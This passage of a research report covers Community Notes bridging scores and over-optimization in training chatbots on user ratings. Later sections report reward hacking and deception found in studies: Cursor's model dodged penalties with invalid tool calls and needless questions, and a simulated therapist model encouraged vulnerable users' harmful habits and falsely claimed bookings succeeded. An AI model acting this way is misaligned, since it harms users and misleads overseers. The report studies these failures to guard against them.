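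X would have to change the rule as well as the model. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the current system, while accepting agreement across either one would be more lenient.

Selvam and colleagues defend using a single axis because additional ones might capture writing style or humour, and the system would then reward agreement between people who like jokes and people who don't. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) add in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that most raters have rated less than 1% of notes, too few to place them reliably in several dimensions. The prediction test addresses the reliability concern for one additional axis, but better predictions don't establish that the disagreement it captures is worth bridging.

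### Slow and missing verdicts

Most notes never get a verdict. X published 8.3% of all notes between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours, according to figures that Truong and colleagues cite. Meta has published about 6% of its notes. One study they cite looked at misleading posts for which users had written accurate notes, and found that X never showed those notes on 74% of the posts. Published notes also have limited benefit because they have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened.

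The demand for more ratings explains part of this. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would have passed if they had received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. But of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

This problem affects small languages more. Notes in Greek script get a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes, and X publishes 7.8% of them, versus 10.9% overall. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. When they did the same for ten language communities, only Hindi stayed below the overall rate. For most languages, then, finding more raters would probably help more than changing the formula.

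In response to criticism of the delays, X tested a new way of combining scores in November 2025, according to a public comment on the website of the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions. This is probably what Laprevotte calls the Gaussian scorer, a second model that entered service that month. It can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has assessed them.

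### Notes that lose their status

A published note can still disappear until X locks its status. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 43,782 notes that appeared on posts between December 2022 and June 2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Notes about health or politics were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by people with many followers.

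Ratings jumped by 39% as soon as a note appeared. People whose past ratings resembled those of the note's author became more supportive, while those with opposing records became more negative. These opponents gave only 7.9% of the ratings in the hours around publication. When Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ratings that opponents gave after publication, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most.

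Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised or strategic ratings, more than poor quality, make notes disappear. The evidence is suggestive, but removing a note's critics will usually raise its score whether or not they were right. A less troubling explanation is that X publishes a note as soon as its score crosses the threshold, so some notes cross it through a lucky run of early ratings and then fall back below it when more people see them. The data can't separate this from backlash or coordinated attacks.

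X now waits 30 to 60 minutes before showing a note that has just passed, and collects more ratings during that time. The delay should screen out some notes that passed by chance, but it can't prevent a reaction that begins only when the public sees the note.

### Giving more weight to raters who track quality

In the core model, every rater has the same influence on a note's intercept once the model has accounted for viewpoint. Goyal and colleagues proposed in April 2026 to change this by adding one number per rater:

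predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u · i_n + f_u · f_n

The new term ρ_u measures how strongly a person's ratings follow the quality of notes, after subtracting their leniency and viewpoint. It starts at 1, which gives X's existing model, and moves as the person rates more notes. Someone who rates at random drifts towards zero. A note's score then becomes a weighted calculation:

i_n = Σ ρ_u · d / (Σ ρ_u² + λ)

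Here d is the rating after subtracting μ, i_u and f_u · f_n, and λ is the penalty. If ρ_u is 1.5 for half of the raters and 0.5 for the other half, equal weighting needs 25% more ratings than this method for the same precision.

Goyal and colleagues show that weighting raters by how well the model predicts their ratings, a more familiar method, would give the most extreme partisans the most influence, because a rater who always supports one side is very predictable.

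They tested their version on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the core model. When they inserted artificial coordinated attacks into the data, the scores of the targeted notes moved much less than under the core model.

"Accuracy" here means closeness to the score a note gets once it has many ratings, because there is no undisputed list of good notes. The comparison was with the core model, which counts all raters equally. X's full system already ignores some unreliable raters, so the improvement over it may be smaller. The method also reduces only what Goyal and colleagues call naive attacks. Accounts that feign agreement might even benefit, because they build histories of rating good and bad notes sensibly, which could earn them a high ρ_u.

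### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte's proposal, from November 2026, keeps the scoring model and adds another way for a note to qualify. X has already published many notes, so a new one should qualify if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence was for some of the published ones.

The rule describes each note by eight numbers, four for each side of the political axis:

- how much support it has, after allowing for each rater's leniency
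- how much opposition it has, with the same allowance
- how many people have rated it
- how many of those are far from the centre

To qualify, a note must do at least as well on all eight numbers as five notes that X published earlier. It also needs a minimum amount of support, and no rejected note may have matched or beaten it on all eight. It must still meet these conditions if either side adds one strongly negative rating. Under this rule, unlike X's current one, another supporting rating can never make a note fail.

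Laprevotte replayed 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. The rule published 105,019 of them, compared with X's 91,670, and agreed with about three quarters of X's choices. When both systems published a note, the rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours, but by an average of 9.3 hours because X takes very long to publish some notes.

To judge quality, Laprevotte used the ratings that X had requested from random contributors, which the rule hadn't seen:

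| Notes published by | Share of these ratings that were "helpful" |
|---|---|
| Both systems | 92.0% |
| X only | 86.5% |
| The precedent rule only | 85.8% |

The 35,945 notes that only the rule published were therefore about as good as those that only X published. About a third of the 35,945 would no longer have qualified by the time X locked their status, and those were worse, at 82.6%. If X rechecked the notes until then, it would be left with 22,351 additional notes.

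In the replay, adding the rule to X's system also made it harder for attackers to suppress notes but easier to get them published. One established account could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under the present system, while five accounts could get 17.7% of their targets published, up from 4.0%. Laprevotte found that a further test, which removes some support before checking whether a note qualifies, narrows this gap but makes the rule slower and publishes fewer notes.

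## Using bridging to train language models

Community Notes has three things that chat ratings mostly lack: several ratings of each item, disagreements that recur across items, and enough ratings from each person to show which side they usually take.

A single rating can't separate an answer's quality from the rater's viewpoint. Suppose a tenant at viewpoint +1 gives a letter a thumbs-up. Leaving out the leniency terms, the letter might have an intercept of 1 and a viewpoint of 0, so that everyone would like it, or an intercept of 0 and a viewpoint of 1, so that only the tenant's side would. Both explain the thumbs-up perfectly. Most chatbot answers have only one reader, while a note on X effectively needs at least ten ratings to reach the public (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

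Note raters see the same political disputes repeatedly, but chatbot users might disagree about abortion in one conversation and about the length of an email in the next. A model fitted to all their ratings would capture whichever division among users best explains those ratings. That could be the division between people who want company and people who want working code, and agreement between those two groups is weak evidence that a political answer is fair.

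Most chatbot users also rate too rarely for a model to estimate their viewpoint. Andreou and Sirivianos left out anyone with fewer than ten ratings. At the rate Meta AI users gave hearts, someone who sends ten messages a day would need almost three years to reach ten. Goyal and colleagues point out that X's model treats new raters as neutral until it has more data. If the model treats nearly everyone as neutral, their viewpoint terms are close to zero, and the bridging score is little more than average approval.

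### Two ways to get the missing ratings

A company can show a sample of answers to a panel and ask the panellists about their views, so it doesn't need their rating histories. Collecting 20 ratings for each of 10,000 answers means 200,000 ratings. If each takes a minute and the company pays £15 an hour, that costs about £50,000, before recruitment and quality checks. A large company can afford this, but the panel would be reading other people's private chats. The company would need those users' permission, or it could use public or invented prompts, which may differ from what people ask in private.

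The alternative is to keep the ordinary ratings and train a reward model with a viewpoint for each rater:

P(thumbs-up from u | x, y) = σ( b_u + q(x, y) + f_u · g(x, y) )

Here b_u is the rater's leniency, f_u is their viewpoint, g is the answer's viewpoint and q is the part of the answer's appeal that doesn't depend on viewpoint. After training, the company uses only q as the reward. Because the model computes q and g from the text, an answer doesn't need several ratings. If one user rates a firm letter and another rates a similar letter, both ratings help to estimate q and g for such letters.

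This only works if the company sets viewpoint zero midway between the two camps. Adding a constant c to every f_u and subtracting c · g from q leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the company can't determine the shared part from the ratings alone. Suppose 90% of raters are at +1 and 10% at −1. If the company sets zero at the average rater's viewpoint, 0.8, its reward becomes q + 0.8g, which weights the camps by their size and restores the majority's advantage.

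The camps may also ask about different things. If only hunters ask about gun licences, the model has no ratings from which to learn what opponents of hunting would think of the answers.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar design for training models to write notes, called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model predicts how various types of user would rate a note. The system calculates the intercept that those ratings would produce and uses it as the reward. The paper describes the method but reports no experiment.

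Storing a viewpoint for each rater creates a serious privacy problem. Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that X's rater factor aligns closely with political ideology. Community Notes contributors signed up to judge contested posts, and X publishes their ratings under pseudonyms. Someone who presses thumbs-up in a chatbot hasn't agreed to be scored on their politics, and the company may store that score with their name, payment details and conversations. The company could delete the scores after training, since the reward needs only q, but it would then have to estimate them again for the next round. It could avoid profiling users by using a panel of volunteers who state their own views.

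### Consensus statements at DeepMind

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did without rating histories by asking people to write down their opinions. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them in small groups. Their system works like this:

1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits.
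2. A language model with 70 billion parameters reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model reads one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how far that person would agree. It does this for every person and candidate.
4. A formula combines the predictions for each candidate, and the group sees the winner.

The formula comes from welfare economics:

W = [ (1/n) · Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

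Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement. When α is 0, W is the mean. As α grows, W approaches the agreement of the least satisfied person, which gives a max-min rule.

Participants preferred their favourite statement from the model to their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time. On questions that had divided the group, at least one statement won everyone's agreement in 41% of cases. When a participant's opinion was left out without anyone being told, that participant agreed with the result less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected the group's particular opinions, at least to some extent.

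Changing α made no reliable difference to average agreement or the least satisfied person's agreement. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements chosen using the mean already reflected minority views. The aggregation rule may matter less when a model can write new compromises than when it must pick between two fixed answers.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The system turns the predictions into rankings of the candidate statements, then picks a winner in a simulated election, using a voting rule that near-duplicate statements can't distort. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

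In a test with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, even though the mediators could earn a bonus for winning. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one about two thirds of the time. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay about the system, credits most of the endorsement to the simulated election.

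The Habermas Machine first receives the opinions of the five people it writes for, but a chatbot writes for one person and usually has no information about the others whose approval bridging would require.

### AI writers on Community Notes

X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025, but people still do all the rating. Li and Bakker ran one such system for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all marked the AI notes helpful more often than the human notes, with the largest gap among neutral raters.

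X nevertheless published only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. However, raters called the AI notes unnecessary more often, frequently because the system had taken a joke literally.

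Nobody had trained this writer on ratings, but its instructions called for sources from across the political spectrum. A company that trains a model for bridging should therefore compare it with a model that has only been given good instructions.

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, trained a version of the chatbot Grok, called CN Grok, on notes from the programme that people had found helpful. CN Grok is part of a larger system, the Community Writer, which in June 2026 wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X published, while using only 22% of the ratings.

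These results are impressive, but it's unclear how much the training contributed, because the system also drafts notes with an ordinary version of Grok, selects among drafts, rejects weak ones, and withdraws notes that get poor early ratings. Miller and colleagues don't compare CN Grok with the ordinary version. They also don't explain how they turned ratings into a training signal, so we don't know whether CN Grok learned from a bridging score.

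### The closest test with chatbot answers

No published experiment appears to have trained a general chatbot with a bridging score as its reward. In the closest work, an evaluation called *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), opposed groups rated the same answers. It covers 20 disputed American policy questions, with ten prompts per question, mostly adapted from Reddit posts, and eight answers per prompt. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four of these questions and rated one answer on each, giving about 19 ratings per answer.

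They looked for the answer with *maximum equal approval*. They first removed any answer if another had higher approval on one side and at least equal approval on the other. From the rest, they picked the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. Unlike X's score, this measure doesn't let strong approval on one side make up for weaker approval on the other.

The winner was most often a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs. The two sides' approval of balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average, and people rated these answers less than 10% lower than answers written for their own side. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) had feared worse results for the most bitter disputes, such as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, where he thought the best answer might get only 20%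 approval from each side.

This is good evidence that opposed groups can approve of the same political answer. But participants judged replies to other people's prompts, and someone who has just typed an angry question may be less pleased with a balanced reply. The balanced answers also came from instructing GPT-5.4, so the study can't show what training a model on approval would do.

### Flattering a camp and flattering a person

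Bridging can reduce sycophancy towards a group's views. The invented figures below are for two answers to a political question and two answers to someone asking whether their business plan is good. Camp +1 contains 70% of the raters.

| Answer | Approval in camp +1 | Approval in camp −1 | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses camp +1's politics | 95% | 20% | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Presents both sides | 70% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
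| Flatters the user's plan | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Points out its faults | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On the political question, the plain average scores the partisan answer higher and bridging scores the balanced one higher, but both methods score flattery higher on the business plan. People on the left and right may enjoy praise equally, so the bridging model counts its appeal as quality. Max-min and maximum equal approval would also pick flattery here, and adding more camps wouldn't help if they all enjoy praise too.

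*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs cases where raters usually prefer the agreeing answer but the reward model scores agreement lower on average, because a few agreeing answers get very low scores. For example, suppose 95% of agreeing answers score 1, the rest score −30, and answers that don't agree score 0. Raters choose the agreeing answer 69% of the time, yet its average score is −0.55. The low average does little to stop training from increasing agreement, because training can drop the agreeing answers that score −30 and keep the ones that score 1. With β at 1, the ideal policy still multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.6.

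Outside raters could help reduce personal flattery because they have nothing at stake. The person with the business plan wants to hear that it is good, while a panellist can consider whether the answer mentions that the rent exceeds the expected income. If panellists in both camps rated the flattering answer 50% and the candid one 70%, the candid answer would win. This approach still needs testing, although the earlier comparison of chatbots with uninvolved Reddit users gives it some support.

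The improvement would come from asking outsiders, and even a plain average of their ratings would score candid answers higher. The reward model with a viewpoint for each rater would not reduce personal flattery if it learned only from users' ratings of their own chats. The panel is the better choice for this problem, as long as the company asks panellists what would serve the user.

Raters from different groups can still share a flattering belief about a larger group they all belong to. For example, a British panel with members from every party might prefer a generous account of the British Empire, and the company would need raters from other countries to notice the bias.

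### Bland answers and false middles

Li and colleagues warn that models trained on a bridging score may settle on a single "optimally inoffensive" style. Similarly, according to the essay on the Habermas Machine, maximising endorsement in larger groups might produce "short, bland statements".

So far, writing for readers who disagree with each other hasn't made texts shorter. The Habermas Machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for the human mediators' statements. Li and Bakker's AI notes were a third longer than the human notes and cited more sources. But the deliberation groups had only about five members, and a note only has to correct a post, so a chatbot that must please millions of people could still be bland.

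Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or framing. The essay suggests building agreement in stages. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would look for common ground at each table, then within each group of ten tables, then across all ten groups. Neither remedy has experimental support yet.

Blandness is hardest to avoid where people want different things. Suppose tenants who want a firm letter give it 90% approval and the others give it 30%, and the ratings for a friendly letter are the reverse. Both letters get a bridging score of 0.60. A bland letter that everyone rates at 65% beats them, although each tenant would have liked one of the other letters much more. In such cases, a company should let users choose, and keep bridging for questions where it wants to give everyone the same answer.

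The same arithmetic is more worrying when one answer is true. If one camp gives a correct answer 90% and the other gives it 30%, a vague reply that "experts disagree" wins if each camp gives it 65%. Stray responds that raters who value accuracy will reject an answer that leaves out important evidence. That helps when both sides recognise the evidence, but not when one side sincerely believes something false.

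He also argues that only significant positions need representation, meaning those that many people hold or that affect many people. A chatbot then needn't hedge when it says the earth is round. But under this standard, errors are represented if they are popular enough, and a false belief about vaccines may have millions of supporters.

The accuracy of published Community Notes is only partly reassuring. X can withhold a disputed note, and it withholds most notes, but a chatbot normally has to reply. Rewarding the chatbot for approval from opposing camps could push it towards a compromise in the cases where Community Notes would show nothing.

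A better reply is to limit what bridging is used for. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and avoided purely factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. For questions that mix the two, a company could first discard answers that fail a check against reliable sources, then use the bridging score to choose among the rest. People will dispute some of the sources, but at least they can do so openly.

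Accuracy has to be checked separately from the ratings. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well supported but are wrong. They expect the danger to grow as models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim, because raters on both sides could then approve the same convincing but false note.

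## Training on ratings without over-optimizing them

After choosing a score, whether from corrected ratings, a panel or a bridging rule, a company still has to decide how hard to train on it. *Over-optimization* means training past the point where higher scores mean better answers. Reinforcement learning makes every high-scoring habit more common, including those that score well by mistake, so a small error in the score can become a large change in the chatbot.

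### How a small tilt grows

The standard training objective is the reward r minus a penalty, β · log(π/π₀), for drifting from the starting model π₀. At the best possible policy, this net reward is the same for every answer. If it weren't, moving some probability from an answer with a lower net reward to one with a higher net reward would improve the total. Solving for π gives

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

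where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one kind of answer always scores higher than another by a fixed gap, training multiplies its odds by exp(gap / β).

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a certain mistaken belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreeing answers 0.5 points higher. A Bradley-Terry model learns a 0.5-point gap when raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, which is close to the 59% found in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena for pairs where one answer was more agreeable.

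| β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 97% |

With a β of 0.1, the chatbot almost always agrees, even though 38% of the raters' choices favored the response that didn't agree. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, but it also pushes the chatbot toward agreeing.

Picking the highest-scoring of several drafts has a similar effect. If 20% of drafts agree with the user and the reward model always scores those highest, the chosen draft agrees 59% of the time when picked from 4 drafts and 97% when picked from 16.

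### When training makes agreement more common

In practice, scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves what matters in that case. Take the starting model's agreeing answers, calculate exp(r/β) for each, and average the results. Then do the same for its other answers. Training increases agreement exactly when the first average is higher. (The paper writes β for what is 1/β here.)

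With gentle training, meaning a large β, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average scores. With stronger training, a few answers with very high scores can decide the result. Suppose 5% of agreeing answers score 3, the rest score 0, and every correction scores 0.5. Corrections have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.15, but the effect of training depends on β:

| β | Odds of agreeing multiplied by |
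|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 |

A light training run would look like progress against sycophancy, but a heavier run with the same reward model would make sycophancy much worse. A company therefore can't assume that a light trial run, with a high β, predicts what a heavier run will do.

The shift also depends on how often the starting model already agrees. Multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises agreement from 20% to 65%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. The risk is therefore fairly low for beliefs the starting model almost always rejects, and greatest for those it agrees with some of the time.

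The paper tests how common such tilts are by adding a user's wrong guess to quiz questions. For each question, it uses public reward models to score 64 generated answers that agree with the guess and 64 that correct it. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Picking the best of more drafts increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

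Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a stricter test on five public reward models. They kept only questions that a reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer to these questions, the reward models scored that answer higher between 24% and 63% of the time.

These reward models didn't learn from thumbs-up clicks, which might favour agreement more strongly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that people who rate answers to their own prompts favour agreement more than independent raters do, partly because they hold any mistaken belief the prompt contains. The paper doesn't test this, but if it is true, ordinary user ratings are especially risky, because users always rate answers to their own prompts.

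### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

The paper's proposed correction subtracts an amount λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. If m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) for agreeing answers and for the rest, the smallest sufficient penalty is

λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the first example, λ is 0.5, which cancels the gap exactly and keeps agreement at 20%. The paper proves that, of all policies that don't increase agreement, this one stays closest to the result of ordinary training. It doesn't make the chatbot any less sycophantic than it was at the start.

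Nobody has tested this exact correction, but the paper cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward was used to pick the best of several drafts.

Wrong agreement is hard to separate from correct agreement in practice. Fein and colleagues tried removing the direction in a reward model's internal activations that corresponds to agreement with the user. A similar method worked well against biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but this one couldn't reduce wrong agreement without reducing correct agreement or causing other problems. A penalty for wrong agreement therefore needs a separate judgment of whether the user's claim is false. If a language model makes that judgment, the model being trained may also learn to exploit the judge's errors.

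### Meta's live test with hearts

In 2025, Han and colleagues at Meta ran the clearest public experiment on these tradeoffs. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and compared them in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each version. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. The helpfulness and safety figures below come from offline tests.

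| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The 95% interval for the smaller increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and it is probably too narrow because the calculation treats prompts from the same user as independent.

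Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Percentages of a Bradley-Terry score are hard to interpret because only the gaps between scores matter. For the larger drop, 0.25 points, the helpfulness model would predict that annotators prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time.

The goodbyes came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the most heavily trained version said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Their answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Length hardly changed because the predictor didn't strongly favour long answers, which the team had checked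 beforehand.

The reward model worked as intended in this test, since users did give more hearts. A better predictor of hearts wouldn't have solved the problem, because hearts were an incomplete measure of what makes an answer good. Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the new versions came back more often.

### A version that scored well and did badly

Version 12 of Meta's social chatbot failed in a different way, because the predicted improvement didn't appear when people used it. Nie and colleagues compare each version with the previous one by generating answers from both to the same prompts and counting how often a reward model prefers the new version's answer. They use two reward models, one trained on conversations from the public and one on internal conversations, such as those with data vendors and content specialists.

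Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on the reward model trained on user traffic, where successful versions usually had between 50% and 65%. Its win rate on the internal reward model was only 43.7%. In the week-long A/B test, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users did, fell by 2.9%. Engagement breadth, which measures how many people used the chatbot and how regularly, rose by just 0.05%.

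Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably. Their other results show how quickly a reward model can become unreliable. One trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in 61% of that month's comparisons from interactive chats, but in only 50% of October's, no better than chance. Adding October's data to its training raised this to 64%, so a company that keeps changing its chatbot also has to keep retraining its reward model.

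After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65% and ideally around 60%. It now treats a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning. The next three versions followed these limits, and engagement rose again. Version 14, for example, increased breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

The ceiling is a sensible precaution, but it is based on only eight public releases and one failure. Version 12 also had to improve on a strong predecessor, since version 11 had just raised engagement depth by 18.2%. Another company's reward model might become unreliable at 58% or stay reliable at 75%.

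Nie and colleagues cite version 12's failure and the biases in user signals as reasons for using their predictors of user behaviour only to select training examples. They don't say that they trained version 12 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Fixing the reward model isn't always enough. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from answers before scoring them, so emojis couldn't earn reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of the earlier messages in each conversation. The team now cleans the training prompts as well.

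### Loopholes in live training

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe two loopholes that appeared when Cursor trained its coding model on live use. One involved the tool calls the model often has to make, such as to read a file. The team originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and the model began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. The team closed this loophole by counting invalid calls as failures.

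The second loophole was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, so asking a question avoided any penalty. The model asked more questions and made fewer edits until the team noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-up predictor, by contrast, scored clarifying questions too low.

In both of Cursor's cases, no score was better than a bad one. A chatbot that learns only from rated answers could similarly learn to give vague or final-sounding replies that unhappy users don't bother to rate. A company can watch for this by tracking the share of answers that get rated.

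Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch than simulated training does, because real users complain when the tricks get in the way of their work. Their A/B test gives this some support, since the trained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The argument is much weaker for a general chatbot, because programmers often find out quickly when code doesn't work, while people who receive flattering advice may never complain.

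### Manipulating the few users who reward it

Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a small group. The formula for the ideal policy applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes any information the chatbot has about the user. If a few users rate harmful encouragement highly and the chatbot can recognise them, training can make it give them that encouragement while still giving everyone else good advice.

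Williams and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. In each round, they trained it with KTO, using the highest-rated sixteenth of its conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones. In one setting, users described problems such as gambling or drinking to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Most users gave high ratings to sound advice, but some gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit.

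Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and behaved well with the rest. At first, short descriptions of the users made the vulnerable ones easy to recognise by mentioning traits such as gullibility. In further tests, half of the users were vulnerable and the clues were less obvious. The model still learned to tell the two groups apart when the only difference was whether a user liked red or blue. When the descriptions were identical, the model had to rely on the conversation itself, and it behaved harmfully with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

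The researchers tried two remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed in public examples of safe and unsafe answers, up to 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks.
- **Filtering.** They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. But in a setting where the model booked tickets and the booking tool always failed, it backfired. Without the filter, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With it, the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

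Filtering can backfire like this because training still favours the highest-rated conversations among those that pass. If a kind of manipulation earns good ratings and the filter misses it, training makes it more common.

Benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored no differently on them from the original model. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading the reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. A company would do better to test the chatbot on prompts like those it trained on, with users who differ in how dependent or easily led they seem.

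### How far to trust simulated users

Williams and colleagues admit that parts of their setup are unrealistic. Their simulated booking tool fails every time, unlike real ones. In another setting, simulated users who took harmful advice then had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The researchers argue that this matters less than it seems, because the effect needs only a small minority of users who reward bad behaviour.

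That is a reasonable reply, but the minority also has to give enough ratings. In the simulation, every conversation got a score. In Meta's training set of 100,000 hearts, 2% of users would give about 2,000 of them, spread over many topics. Dependent users might give more than their share, since hearts are more common in emotional conversations. The simulation suggests that targeted manipulation is a plausible risk for a large company, but it doesn't show how likely or severe it would be.

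*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of work suggesting that training with simulated users holds promise. The best direct comparison with real people, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives reason for more caution. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier. Each talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another got a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers had trained the other two on the earlier ratings, one on everybody's pooled ratings and the other with an adjustment for each person.

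People preferred both trained models to the other two. Adjusting for each person added surprisingly little. Training also made the models more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, and people rewarded all three traits in short conversations. This evidence is important because real people gave the ratings and judged the result. It supports the concern about sycophancy, although the study didn't look for manipulation of a small number of vulnerable users.

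Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in broadly the same order as the real ones. But they predicted individual judgments much less accurately than people's own earlier choices did, raised different topics, and resembled one another far more than real people did. Simulated users may therefore be good enough for comparing models overall, but they are least reliable for studying unusual users, which is necessary for research on targeted manipulation.

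Researchers can also measure manipulation in experiments with real participants, without training a model on their ratings. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. A company could run the same kind of test before and after training on ratings.

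### Comparing the controls

The failures above need different controls. Hearts were an incomplete target, version 12 had an unreliable reward model, and the simulated therapist harmed a few users in ways that did not show up in the averages.

| Control | Incomplete target | Unreliable reward model | Harm to a few users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight on ratings | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage | May not be enough if the reward gap is large |
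| Minimum helpfulness score | Helps if the helpfulness model sees the fault | Helps if the two models' errors differ | Helps if the helpfulness model sees the harm |
| Penalty for drift | Weak against small habits | Helps | Weak, because few answers change |
| Second reward model | Helps if it learned from a different standard | Gives a good warning | Weak if the company looks only at averages |
| Ratings for diagnosis only | Removes the direct reward | Removes the direct reward | Removes the direct reward |

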